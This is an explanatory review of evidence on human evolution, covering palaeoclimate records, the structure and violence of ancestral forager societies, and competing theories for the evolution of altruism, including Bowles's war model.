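A generation of 25 years takes up, on average, about a third of a centimetre in the Koora core and a little over a centimetre in the Chew Bahir core. The Chew Bahir team scanned its core every 5 millimetres but analysed the results in steps of 100 years, or four generations. Dating adds a much larger uncertainty. The Koora team dates the end of the long freshwater period to 470,000 years ago, give or take 15,000 years (600 generations).

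The evidence also mixes different places. Wind and rivers carry leaf waxes into a lake from the surrounding land, so the mud contains traces of plants from places that a band of hominins may never have visited. Faith and colleagues give an example of how misleading this mixing can be. If the boundary between a grassland and a riverside wood moves back and forth across a site for long enough, the combined remains will look like those of a "wooded grassland" in which no hominin ever lived. Many reconstructions of fossil sites average over thousands to hundreds of thousands of years.

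The Koora core shows tall grasses and returning woodland, but researchers have interpreted a core from the Magadi basin, less than 20 kilometres away, as a record of increasing dryness in the same period. People at Koora obtained obsidian from 25 to 95 kilometres away, so they could have used resources from both basins, either by walking between them or through their neighbours. A drought in one basin might therefore have been a disaster, or it might only have made people move.

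The theory of variability selection depends on how people could respond to climate swings. Foerster and colleagues think that hominins could have followed their habitats through cycles of about 20,000 years, but that swings of less than 1,000 years were too fast for that, and too fast for genetic adaptation alone in such a slow-breeding species. They suggest that people adapted mainly by learning from one another. Genetic adaptation may still have contributed, because a thousand years is 40 generations, and steady selection of the median strength found in other species can shift a trait noticeably in about 25. Whether genes could keep up depends on the strength of selection, which sediment cores don't record.

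### Whose surroundings count?

All of this assumes that the people near these lakes were our ancestors, but they may have contributed little to later generations. Faith and colleagues cite an estimate that the hominin fossil record samples less than 1 to 2 per cent of Africa's land. The Rift is prominent in accounts of human origins partly because sediment there buried bones quickly and erosion has since exposed them.

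Most researchers now think *Homo sapiens* developed in several African regions rather than a single birthplace. Foerster and colleagues describe this view as a general consensus and cite a 2018 paper by Eleanor Scerri and others on subdivided populations. The mix of features in fossils from Panga ya Saidi, in Kenya, also fits an origin across the continent, according to *A spatiotemporally explicit paleoenvironmental framework for the Middle Stone Age*. Geneticists, including Ragsdale and colleagues in 2023 and Cousins and colleagues in 2025, have investigated the same idea using the DNA of living people.

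If human ancestors lived in several regions, the average selection pressure depends on how much each region contributed to later humans' ancestry. Suppose a trait raises the number of children by 2 per cent in one region and lowers it by 1 per cent in three others. If all four regions contributed equally, the average effect is −0.25 per cent. If the first region supplied half the ancestry, the average effect is +0.5 per cent (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1). Even perfect climate records from all four regions would not show how much ancestry each one supplied.

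Genetic evidence could help, but the size of a past population is hard to separate from its structure. Geneticists estimate size from how often copies of a gene trace back to a shared ancestor at a given time. In one freely mixing population of N breeding people, two copies have a 1 in 2N chance of descending from the same copy in the previous generation. If the same people are split into two isolated halves, the chance rises to 1 in N for two copies in the same half and falls to zero for copies in different halves. A change in who mated with whom can therefore look like a change in the number of people.

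Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the ancestral human population went through a bottleneck, a drastic fall in numbers, about 900,000 years ago. Other researchers contest this. If a small group did give rise to everyone alive today, the conditions where it lived would matter far more than conditions elsewhere, and chance would have played a larger part in which traits survived. If there was no bottleneck, our ancestors at that time could have lived in many habitats.

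### How one site can move a date

Until recently, accounts of human evolution in Africa rarely included wet tropical forest. The oldest secure evidence of people living in such forest dated from about 18,000 years ago. *Humans in Africa's wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago* (Ben Arous, Blinkhorn and colleagues, 2025) moved that date back to about 150,000 years ago with evidence from a single site, Bété I in Côte d'Ivoire.

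An Ivorian and Russian team had dug there between 1982 and 1993 and found stone tools, but could not date them reliably. In 2020, Ben Arous's team cleaned the old trench and took 37 sediment samples. It measured signals that build up in quartz grains after burial, and dated the deepest tools to about 150,000 years ago. Pollen, plant waxes and leaf particles pointed to wet forest. One sample contained flower fragments, which had probably fallen on the spot.

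The original tools from Bété I disappeared during the civil war of 2011, and quarrying destroyed the site soon after the team had sampled it. Had the team come two years later, textbooks might still describe rainforest as a barrier to early humans. The find rules out the idea that people kept to grassland and coasts until late in their history, but it does not show that they evolved any particular trait in forests.

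The earliest known example of anything is probably later than the actual first one. Faith and colleagues cite an estimate that the dates when hominin species arose and died out are uncertain by about half a million years on average. The same problem affects the dates for meat eating and controlled fire, which some theories of the large human brain depend on.

Carbon in the teeth of the earliest possible hominins indicates an ape-like diet, presumably fruit and leaves, according to *Dart and the Taung juvenile*. Ben‐Dor and Barkai think that hominins came to need animal food only with the genus *Homo*, and they apply their theory to roughly the last two million years. Hominins that lived between those two points could have eaten meat occasionally. Cut marks on a bone prove that someone butchered an animal, but not that meat was a regular food. One well-preserved carcass can therefore push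 back the date of the earliest known butchery without changing the date at which hominins came to rely on meat.

Early fire use is even harder to date. Burnt bone or reddened soil may come from a fire started by lightning. Even a clear hearth shows only that people kept a fire going, and they may have taken it from a natural blaze. The oldest accepted sites for using, keeping and making fire are different, and a theory about cooking depends on a fourth date, when most people began cooking on most days. That date is probably much later than the first hearth and can't be identified from a single find.

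New discoveries seem unlikely to overturn some general facts. Hominins lived in mixed and changing landscapes, and by 150,000 years ago our own species could live in habitats as different as savanna and wet forest. Arguments that depend only on a long history of varied surroundings can rely on these facts. The evidence is much weaker for arguments that depend on a particular habitat, rate of change or ancestral population, since a new sediment core, skull or genetic model could overturn any of these conclusions.

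## What kinds of society did ancestral humans live in, and how violent were they?

To work out how many ancestral humans camped together and how often they killed their neighbours, researchers rely mainly on descriptions of foragers (people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering) that anthropologists and travellers have written over the last few centuries. Environmental records such as lake cores can show that a valley dried out, but they don't answer these questions.

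The standard picture of ancestral society comes from these descriptions. Singh and Glowacki (2022), who dispute it in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, trace it to a 1966 symposium called "Man the Hunter". In its present form, the picture is that people lived in bands of up to several dozen, moved often, stored very little and shared food as insurance against bad luck. Each band belonged to a population of hundreds or a few thousand people who spoke the same language, and adults of the same age and sex were roughly equal. Comparative studies, including Frank Marlowe's, repeatedly find an average band size of about 25 people, which some researchers call a "magic number".

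The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers had to enforce this equality. Strong individuals dominate weak ones in most primate groups, but in forager bands the weak united against anyone who tried to dominate them. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* lists ridicule, ostracism, exile and execution among their methods. *The economics of early inequality* adds more mundane reasons. Mobile foragers can't accumulate much, everyone has access to weapons, and sharing protects a hunter who comes home with nothing. If these reasons are right, equality depends on how people live, and it might disappear where they could store food or keep others away from it.

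In 2011, Kim Hill and colleagues compared foraging societies and found that both men and women may stay with their parents' band or leave it, and that most members of a band are not close relatives. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* reports that the Agta of the Philippines live in camps much like those of the Ache in Paraguay, the Hadza in Tanzania and the Ju/'hoansi (often called the !Kung) in southern Africa. These peoples did not copy one another, so foraging itself may produce such camps, and may have done so in the past. This is probably the best argument for using living foragers as evidence about the past.

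### Why living foragers can mislead

The resemblance could have another cause. Farmers took much of the best land, and most recent foragers have had farming neighbours. Two studies tested whether foragers were left with worse land by comparing yearly plant growth where recent foragers and farmers live, and found no difference. Singh and Glowacki consider this a weak test. The comparison left out industrial societies, and therefore the fertile valleys of the Nile, the Ganges and the Mississippi. It also counted wood, so rainforests scored high even though people can't eat most of what grows there.

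Farming neighbours also change how foragers live. The Mbuti of the Congo rainforest got an estimated 60 per cent of their calories through exchange with farmers. The Penan of Borneo, whom outsiders once considered extremely primitive, seem to have moved around to collect rattan, beeswax and edible birds' nests for trade with China. Even the Ju/'hoansi, the most common stand-in for Stone Age people, may have had stronger leaders before herders and their headmen took control of the land in the 1920s. A writer in 1928 wrote that Ju/'hoansi leaders had considerable influence, while an anthropologist who described the leaders in the 1950s found that they mostly voiced what the group had agreed. If both were right, some of the equality the Ju/'hoansi are famous for is only about a century old.

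The archaeologist Martin Wobst warned in 1978 that colleagues who interpret prehistoric remains through ethnography, the written description of living peoples, also inherit its blind spots. An anthropologist who spends a year or two with one small group learns a lot about camp life but sees little of regional gatherings. The Ju/'hoansi used to hold a six-week initiation that drew young men from 100 kilometres away or more. One anthropologist guessed that a large initiation could bring together over 200 people, but the custom faded as herders moved into the area. Camp sizes also varied more than the "magic number" for a typical band would suggest. Nine Ju/'hoansi camps recorded in 1964 had between 9 and 117 residents.

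Archaeologists can study people who lived before farming, but stones, bones and shells reveal little about who gave orders or who married whom. Much of the evidence is also out of reach because most of the shores where people could have lived are now under water. The sea is about 120 metres higher than at the height of the last ice age, and it has rarely been as high as it is now in the past 200,000 years.

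### Were some ancestral societies large and unequal?

The lost shores matter because recent foragers with rich, reliable food often lived in large, settled and unequal communities. When the Spanish described the Calusa of southern Florida in the mid-1500s, a hereditary ruler governed 50 to 60 villages, collected tribute and supported full-time soldiers. The Calusa grew a few plants, but their wealth came from fish and other food from the water. Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions of the world. They reason that people stay where food is dense and dependable, and that whoever controls the best spot can then demand something in return for access, up to the point where others would rather leave.

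Many accounts of human evolution leave such peoples out. Boehm excluded them from his database of 150 forager societies that he considered suitable models for the Late Pleistocene, which began about 129,000 years ago. Marlowe recommended excluding them from models of all but the last part of that period. A sample that excludes settled foragers can't show whether ancestral foragers were sometimes settled.

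Singh and Glowacki argue that people lived in rich habitats long before farming. They map 27 African sites, dated to between about 130,000 and 40,000 years ago, where people used dense and reliable food sources. Four of these have shell middens, which are thick heaps of discarded shells. A few such places could have held many people. If 499 patches of 100 square kilometres held 13 people each, and one more patch of the same size held 2,500, the highest density recorded among New Guinean foragers, that one patch would hold more than a quarter of the roughly 9,000 people. Because selection acts on people, a rare but densely populated habitat could have contributed a lot to the average selection pressure.

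This argument is weak where it infers social structure from diet, because a shell heap shows that people ate shellfish but not that they had chiefs. Only five of the 34 examples begin before the end of the Pleistocene, and the oldest is about 29,000 years old. Singh and Glowacki also argue that people seek dominance even in egalitarian bands because their ancestors lived in varied societies. Boehm's account explains this too, since our ancestors could have inherited the drive for dominance from earlier primates and then had to restrain it.

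Richly furnished graves, such as those at Sungir in Russia, suggest that some Europeans lived in unequal societies within the last 35,000 years. Many of these graves belong to children, who were very unlikely to have earned their ivory ornaments. Wengrow and Graeber, in *Farewell to the childhood of man*, propose that Ice Age people deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality, helped by strong seasonal changes. Some recent Arctic peoples also changed how they lived with the seasons, moving between small mobile camps in summer and large settled villages in winter.

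*Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* reports that graves and houses rarely show institutionalised inequality before the Holocene, the period since the Pleistocene ended, although short episodes may prove more common than the record now indicates. This supports the standard picture less strongly than it might seem, because many coastal sites are missing, but their absence isn't evidence of inequality either. It seems safe to say that small mobile bands were common and that other arrangements existed by about 30,000 years ago. Earlier ones are plausible, at least for *Homo sapiens*. Living foragers are a much poorer guide to *Homo erectus*, because nobody knows how similar its abilities were to ours.

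### Women's hunting and the effect of coding decisions

Recorded foragers divide work by gender, though flexibly. Men usually do most of the hunting, while women do more of the gathering and the care of young children. Hunting large animals is an unreliable source of food. Among the Hadza, men rarely succeed at it and plants make up most of the diet, according to *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*.

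In *The Myth of Man the Hunter*, Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2023) challenged this division of labour. They chose 391 foraging societies using a database called D-PLACE and found explicit information on hunting for 63 of them. They recorded whether women hunted in each society, yes or no, and the answer was yes in 79 per cent. An earlier count, which Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman cite, gave 7 per cent.

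Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues re-examined the same ethnographic sources in *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real* (2024). The earlier study had coded the Hadza as a society where women hunt, although hunting supplied 1.2 per cent of the food that women brought in. It had coded the Jahai of Malaysia as a society where women don't hunt because an ethnographer wrote that they never do, but it coded the !Kung the other way despite an almost identical statement. It had also counted the !Kung twice, the second time as the Ju/'hoansi. Venkataraman's team replaced the yes-or-no coding with a scale from "never" to "frequently" and separated animals of 45 kilograms or more from smaller ones.

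The team also found 18 societies in D-PLACE that had good information on hunting but were missing from the sample. None of the 18 had reports of women hunting. The fourth and fifth rows below add these societies to the 63.

| Sample | What counts as women hunting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues' 63 societies | any documented case, original coding | 50 of 63 (79%) |
| The same 63 | "sometimes" or "frequently", recoded | 35 of 63 (56%) |
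| The same 63 | the same, large animals only | 9 of 63 (14%) |
| The 63 plus 18 omitted societies | original coding | 50 of 81 (62%) |
| The 63 plus 18 omitted societies | "sometimes" or "frequently", recoded | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Earlier count by Gurven and Hill (2009) | women hunt | 13 of 179 (7%) |

One of the criticisms is less convincing. Venkataraman and colleagues suspect biased selection because 22 of the 63 societies came from outside D-PLACE, and 18 of those 22 (82 per cent) were counted as a yes. But so were 32 of the 41 societies from D-PLACE (78 per cent), so adding the other 22 hardly changed the result.

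In *Correction*, Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2024) defended including small farming societies that forage, and explained that they had counted any killing of a land vertebrate or bird as hunting, whatever word the ethnographer used. By this rule, a woman who kills a lizard while digging for roots is hunting. Much of the dispute is about this definition. Even the critics, in their recoding, list !Kung women as sometimes hunting small or medium animals, although two ethnographers wrote that these women do not hunt.

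Both sides accept that women hunt in many societies, and both sets of figures are consistent with men killing most of the large animals. A researcher would need to know how much food each sex obtained and at what risk to estimate a selection pressure, but the figures only show whether women hunt in each society. Ancient hunting habits may also have differed from recent ones. A woman and a man buried in the Peruvian Andes about 9,000 years ago both had stone points worn from use, and *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points* concludes that both probably hunted large mammals.

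### How many people died by violence?

According to *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, few researchers still believe that foragers were always peaceful, but researchers disagree about how much violence there was. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) tried to measure the share of adult deaths due to war. He examined 34 sources and rejected many of the data as unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate. He also excluded farmers, herders and mounted hunters, but kept settled foragers. His final list has 15 archaeological entries and 8 peoples described by ethnographers. War accounts for an average of 14 per cent of adult deaths in both the archaeological and the ethnographic sets.

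The figures behind the average range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 per cent at Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile valley in Sudan. Eight of the 15 archaeological figures are 8 per cent or lower, so a few violent sites raise the mean considerably. By the dates Bowles lists, only Jebel Sahaba and a nearby cemetery, where the figure is 3 per cent, are clearly from the Pleistocene.

Bowles took his Jebel Sahaba figure from the original excavation report of 1968. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, examined 61 of the skeletons under a microscope and found 106 previously unrecorded lesions. Thirty-eight people (62 per cent) had injuries, but many of the injuries had healed, and only 16 people (26 per cent) had wounds from around the time of death.

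A count of bone wounds misses many killings, because an arrow in the belly may leave the skeleton unmarked. One person at Jebel Sahaba, probably a man, was found with 17 pieces of stone, only two of them stuck in bone. If everyone with such pieces inside the body also counts as a victim, the share of victims rises to 54 per cent. It reaches about 64 per cent if those who shared a grave with a victim died at the same time. Archaeologists couldn't make this correction at most sites, since excavators would have overlooked the plain flakes that made up almost half of the weapon parts at Jebel Sahaba.

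Earlier writers had often cited the cemetery as evidence of organised warfare, and it was unclear whether the dead came from a single conflict. The new study found that ten people had both healed and unhealed injuries, and that some burials had disturbed older ones. Men, women and children were among the injured, and the ages at death did not fit a single catastrophe. Crevecoeur's team concludes that raids or ambushes happened repeatedly, probably as groups competed for territory while the climate changed. People may have reserved the cemetery for victims of violence, but the team thinks this less likely, partly because healed forearm fractures of the kind people get when warding off a blow are about as common at Wadi Halfa, a nearby cemetery. However, injuries of all kinds affected only 22 per cent of the people buried there, so Jebel Sahaba can't be taken as typical of the whole valley.

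Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, is the closest African parallel. The people found there appear to have died violently between 10,500 and 9,500 years ago and received no clear burial, but other researchers dispute the evidence. Even if it was a massacre, it happened after the Pleistocene, and we can't calculate a rate of violent death from it without knowing how many members of the same population died in other ways.

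Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) instead considered only mobile band societies and sorted recorded killings by who committed them and why. Most were homicides, often over personal quarrels, and only a minority counted as war. Bowles used a broader definition of war, which may explain why these results seem to contradict his. He included any event in which a coalition from one group tries to harm someone in another, such as an ambush or a revenge murder. If three brothers ambush the man from the next band who killed their father, Bowles would count the death as war, while Fry and Söderberg might count it as a feud.

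The two studies also measured different quantities. A society with few killings, all of them in raids, would look warlike by Fry and Söderberg's measure but peaceful by Bowles's. Bowles included settled foragers, but this did not raise his ethnographic average, which increases to 18 per cent without the four peoples he marks as settled or partly horticultural. The remaining four peoples are too few to show that mobile foragers fought more.

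José María Gómez and colleagues (2016) compared mammal species by the share of deaths caused by members of the same species, then used the mammal family tree to predict the human share from those of our relatives. Their prediction is well below Bowles's average. It describes what we would expect from ancestry alone, not what happened in any particular society, and it covers all killing within a species, including infanticide.

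Different kinds of aggression may have different evolutionary histories. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared five kinds in 100 primate species, including humans. It found that ancestry had more effect on lethal aggression than on mild aggression, and the most effect on the killing of adults. This gives some support to inferring human killing from killing in related species, but it is also a reason not to combine infanticide and raids in one figure.

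A defensible estimate is that violence between groups caused between a few per cent and about 15 per cent of adult deaths on average over the long run. Bowles's mean is a reasonable upper limit because places where people noticed wounds are more likely to have produced usable data, which would make the mean too high, although hidden soft-tissue wounds would make it too low. The many low figures on his list and the mammal comparison both support a lower limit of a few per cent. Single populations could fall far outside this range, as the two neighbouring Nile cemeteries show. Nearly all the figures come from the last 16,000 years, so applying the range to earlier humans is an assumption. Most injuries on Middle and Upper Pleistocene hominin bones had healed, which shows that people got hurt but not how many died. Bowles argues that war at the level he estimated could have spread costly altruism,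 but his argument is weaker if the true figure is near the bottom of the range.

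## Which selection pressures produced kindness and other human values?

Bowles's theory that war spread altruism is one of at least seven explanations of human kindness. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's expected number of children and raises someone else's, so selection ought to remove it. Some of the theories explain how such behaviour could spread anyway. According to others, kindness usually benefited the kind person. Researchers understand the origins of some human motives, such as the taste for sugar, much better than those of kindness.

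### From the taste for sugar to the love of art

The liking for sweet taste has about as clear an origin as any human motive. Most newborn mammals share it, and cats, which are an exception, provide some of the best evidence for why it evolved. They eat almost nothing but meat, a gene for part of their sweet receptor no longer works, and they take no interest in sugar. A taste that persists in fruit-eaters and disappears in animals that never eat fruit very probably spread because it led animals to sugar.

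The case for parental care is at least as strong. All mammal mothers feed milk to young that would otherwise die, and the hormone oxytocin helps trigger maternal behaviour in animals as different as rats and sheep. A ewe that ignores her only lamb loses it, so the motive to care for young directly affects reproduction. Care by fathers is harder to explain, because few male mammals provide any and nobody knows exactly when human fathers began to.

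Most monkeys and apes compete for rank, and high-ranking animals usually eat better and often have more offspring. The human desire for status probably evolved for similar reasons, but it takes more forms. People defer willingly to a skilled hunter or healer, but they may resist a man who tries to rule them by force. How much each kind of status helped our ancestors reproduce depended on how equal their societies were, which archaeologists have not settled.

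Even the general selection pressure behind curiosity and art is uncertain. Rats, crows and monkeys explore new objects when they aren't hungry, and an animal that already knows where the water is will do better in a drought. But exploring can also get an animal killed, and nobody has shown why humans evolved to stay curious into old age despite that risk. Darwin thought music began in courtship. Others think it bound groups together, and Steven Pinker has argued that it is a by-product that pleases senses evolved for other uses. Evidence of design helps explain why the eye evolved, but it is little help with art because a song or a drawing can take almost any form.

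The selection pressures behind kindness to strangers are about as uncertain as those behind curiosity and art. Researchers have far more precise theories of kindness, but they lack the measurements of the past that would let them choose between those theories. The behaviour is easy to find. *Why humans might help strangers* mentions people who give up a seat on the bus or donate to charities whose recipients they will never meet. In the dictator game, a volunteer divides real money with an anonymous stranger who has no say, and many volunteers give some of it away.

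### Relatives, partners and helpers

William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, published in 1964, explains kindness to relatives. By Hamilton's rule, an inherited tendency to help them spreads when

rb > c

Here r is relatedness, b is the recipient's gain in children and c is the helper's loss. Selection favors helping a first cousin, whose relatedness is 1/8, only if the cousin gains more than eight times what the helper loses. Strictly speaking, r measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene than an average member of the population. For a random stranger, r is therefore zero, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favor helping.

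Kin selection requires ancestors who lived near their relatives and had some way of recognising them, and both are almost certain. It explains care for children and siblings well but general kindness poorly, because most members of a forager band are not close relatives, as Kim Hill's team found. Kinship does not fully explain cooperation among chimpanzees either. *The limited impact of kinship on cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Langergraber, Mitani and Vigilant, 2007) reports this result for males in an unusually large community at Ngogo, in Uganda.

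Unrelated people can still gain by taking turns helping each other. The biologist Robert Trivers worked out the conditions for this in 1971. Helping must take little from the helper and benefit the recipient a lot, and the two people must be likely to meet again. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* illustrates the temptation to cheat with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn €3 each if both cooperate and €1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns €5 and the other player nothing, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

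Repeated play can reverse this. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, and the partner plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Someone who always cooperates earns 3/(1 − w) in total on average. Someone who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating earns more if w is above one half, which means pairs play more than two rounds on average.

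People who camped together for months would easily have met that condition. But reciprocity works best between two people. In a large group, someone who stops helping because one member cheated also hurts everyone who didn't cheat.

Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2013) put more weight on how people choose their partners. Suppose a hunt by two people yields 10 kilograms of meat. A hunter who insists on taking 6 gets more per hunt than one who takes 5. But if his reputation limits him to finding a partner for seven hunts out of ten, he brings home 42 kilograms, while a fair hunter who finds a partner for all ten brings home 50. Selection could then favour people who sincerely want to be fair, since sincerity may protect a reputation better than constantly calculating when to be fair.

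This theory requires that people can change partners and know how others have behaved. Living foragers meet both conditions, because families move between camps and there is little privacy. But people can still lack reliable information about each other. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, studied a related process, in which people help those with a good reputation. They note that in earlier models it worked only when all the relevant information was reliable and public. Otherwise people disagree about who deserves help, and cooperation can break down. Reputation also gives people no reason to be generous when no one can find out.

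The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy traces human kindness to shared childcare, or cooperative breeding. A forager mother often has another baby long before her older children can feed themselves, so she relies on help from grandmothers, fathers, siblings and others. Hrdy argues that infants who were good at engaging these helpers survived more often, and that this made humans unusually attentive to other people's feelings.

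The theory assumes that mothers could not raise their children alone, but it is unknown when human mothers began to depend on help. Evidence from other primates is mixed. Silk and House (2011), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Human Prosocial Sentiments*, report that marmosets and capuchins deliver food to others in experiments, whereas chimpanzees and tamarins do not do so consistently. Marmosets fit the theory because they share care of their young, but tamarins also share care and do not consistently deliver food. The type of task also matters, since chimpanzees will help others reach a goal even though they don't consistently deliver food.

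### Killing the bullies

Boehm found that foragers sometimes execute men who try to dominate them. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that such killings gradually removed genes for quick-tempered aggression and so tamed our species, a process he calls self-domestication. As evidence he points to the smaller faces and lighter build of *Homo sapiens*, which resemble changes in domesticated animals, although softer food could also have reduced the size of human faces.

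A made-up example shows that even rare executions could have had an effect. Suppose that in each generation a group kills the most aggressive 1 per cent of its men before they have children. The remaining men are 0.027 standard deviations less aggressive on average. The effect on the next generation is half as large, because the group kills no women. If heritability is 0.4, average aggression falls by about 0.0054 standard deviations per generation, or by one standard deviation in about 185 generations (under 5,000 years). If half of the victims were ordinary men with powerful enemies, the change would take almost twice as long.

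Nobody knows how often ancestral groups executed people, how well they chose their victims or how many children the victims already had. The theory also depends on coalitions that could kill a strong man without much risk to themselves, which probably required weapons and a way to agree on a plan. Even if all this is right, it better explains why people restrain their tempers than why they give things away.

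### Could war have favoured altruists?

Darwin thought that tribes with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would defeat other tribes. But within each tribe, the brave die more often, while those who hang back survive to have children. Bowles made Darwin's idea precise enough to calculate with, but war's role in human evolution is among the most contentious topics in the field, as Glowacki notes in *Myths About the Evolution of War*.

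In his model each group has a probability k, in every generation, of fighting a decisive war. The losing group dies out, and the winning group takes over its territory and splits in two. Altruists pay a cost c, the share of their expected offspring that they give up, but they make their group more likely to win. Bowles shows that altruism spreads when

F<sub>ST</sub>/(1 − F<sub>ST</sub>) > c/(2kλ) − 1/n

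F<sub>ST</sub> is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. If it is zero, winning and losing groups have the same proportion of altruists, so war can't favour altruism. λ (λ<sub>A</sub> in Bowles's notation) measures how steeply a group's chance of winning rises with its share of altruists. n is the number of group members in a single generation, and the term 1/n is included because altruists belong to the group they help to save.

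Half of the groups that fight a war lose it, so the share of deaths due to war, δ, is k/2. Substituting k = 2δ gives the largest cost at which altruism can still spread:

c* = 4δλ × [F<sub>ST</sub>/(1 − F<sub>ST</sub>) + 1/n]

Bowles uses λ = 2 and n = 26. At this value of λ, a group with ten percentage points fewer altruists than its opponent has an expected mortality 1.5 times as high. He admits that λ can't be estimated for hunter-gatherers, and halving it would halve every result. Using an F<sub>ST</sub> of 0.040 for Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, Australia, he finds that altruists could bear a fitness loss of 13.3 per cent if war was as deadly as among the Murngin, and 2.9 per cent if it was as deadly as among the Anbara. Even a 3 per cent loss is large, because without war it would reduce altruists from 90 to 10 per cent of a group in about 150 generations.

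In *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*, Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues (2011) objected to Bowles's F<sub>ST</sub> figures, which had a median of 0.075. Some came from DNA that only mothers or only fathers pass on, which can mislead if one sex moves between groups more than the other. Many also compared peoples who lived too far apart to have fought. Langergraber's team used DNA inherited from both parents and compared only human groups within 500 kilometres of each other on the same land mass. The average F<sub>ST</sub> was 0.005 for 253 pairs of hunter-gatherer groups and 0.013 for the 14 pairs whose languages came from different families.

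The table gives c* for low, middle and high values of both quantities. The figures in brackets leave out the 1/n term, as Bowles does for very large groups.

| Share of deaths due to war | F<sub>ST</sub> = 0.005 (all hunter-gatherer pairs) | F<sub>ST</sub> = 0.013 (different language families) | F<sub>ST</sub> = 0.075 (Bowles's median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% (0.1%) | 1.2% (0.3%) | 2.9% (1.9%) |
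| 8% | 2.8% (0.3%) | 3.3% (0.8%) | 7.7% (5.2%) |
| 14% | 4.9% (0.6%) | 5.8% (1.5%) | 13.4% (9.1%) |

The largest bearable loss of expected offspring varies 13-fold across the table, and 75-fold without the 1/n term. The bracketed figures are the better measure of altruism. With 26 members and 14 per cent mortality, altruists recover up to 4.3 per cent of their expected offspring because their altruism makes their own group more likely to survive. A trait whose initial loss is smaller than this benefits its carrier, so only 0.6 percentage points of the 4.9 per cent in the bottom left cell are a real sacrifice.

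Bowles also considers a warrior who has a 20 per cent chance of dying in each war his group wins, while the group's other members survive. If the group loses, warriors and non-warriors both die. The warrior's cost is then 0.2δ. Since c* is also proportional to δ, war mortality cancels out, and with λ = 2 the trait spreads if F<sub>ST</sub>/(1 − F<sub>ST</sub>) + 1/n is greater than 0.025. At Bowles's median F<sub>ST</sub>, this condition holds for groups of any size. At 0.013 it holds only if n is below about 85, and at 0.005 only if n is below about 50. If n is below 40, the warrior gains on balance and is not an altruist. Better estimates of group size and genetic differentiation might settle whether this kind of bravery could spread, but better counts of arrow wounds would not, because the condition doesn't depend on war mortality.

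Langergraber's values may be too low. They come from microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA, which Bowles notes are likely to underestimate F<sub>ST</sub>. Langergraber and colleagues also accept that an occasional isolated population could have been different enough for altruism to evolve there. But they also have an objection that doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Neighbouring chimpanzee groups had an average F<sub>ST</sub> of 0.014, and raids seem to kill as large a share of adult chimpanzees as war does in traditional human societies. If war between genetically distinct groups were enough, chimpanzees should cooperate as people do.

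One possible answer is that cooperation is more advantageous when it is already common. According to *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals*, two species in similar conditions could then remain at very different levels of cooperation. This might explain why the difference lasts, but not what first made human ancestors more cooperative.

War may still be better than other shared tasks at producing cooperation. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, modelled groups that either faced a natural challenge, such as predators, or competed with other groups. Groups facing a natural challenge evolved to make an effort only if the benefits were large enough relative to the effort required, because members could leave the work to others. Competing groups always made some effort, because success depended on doing better than the other side. But when members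 were poor at working together, roughly one person in each group did all the work and the rest contributed nothing.

### Culture as a substitute for genetic differences

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argue that groups differ much more in their customs than in their genes. Migrants bring their genes but often adopt local customs, and people punish those who break the rules, so cultural differences can survive migration that would even out genetic ones. Groups with cooperative customs then win wars, attract newcomers or get copied by their neighbours. In this account, called cultural group selection, genes that help people learn and follow local norms spread later, because people who break the norms suffer.

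*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* measured these differences using 49 cultural traits in 759 people from several groups, including the Turkana, who are herders in Kenya. The cultural equivalent of F<sub>ST</sub> between ethnolinguistic groups ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. In Bowles's formula, with 8 per cent war mortality and no 1/n term, altruists could then bear a fitness loss of 6 to 18 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for Langergraber's genetic values. This assumes that children copy their parents' cooperation as reliably as they inherit genes, which is unlikely, but the gap is large enough that the cultural figure would still be higher if children often miscopied.

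A simulation in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* shows one way cooperation could have arisen. A tendency to internalise norms evolved over about 1,200 generations. Differences in behaviour between groups then grew quickly, and cooperation rose with them, although genetic differences between groups stayed small.

The theory requires that ancestral groups had lasting differences in norms and that competition rewarded the more cooperative groups. Present-day groups clearly have such differences. But the Kenyan groups in the study have up to several hundred thousand members, far more than a Pleistocene band, and nobody can measure the study's 49 customs in a band from that time. Norms also don't have to be kind, so the theory depends on cruel or wasteful norms having lost out often enough.

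### Generosity to people one will never meet again

*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who leaves a tip in a foreign restaurant they will never visit again. Most of these theories have trouble explaining the tip, because the waiter isn't a relative and can't return the favour, and nobody the traveller knows is watching. Players in anonymous one-shot games are in the same position.

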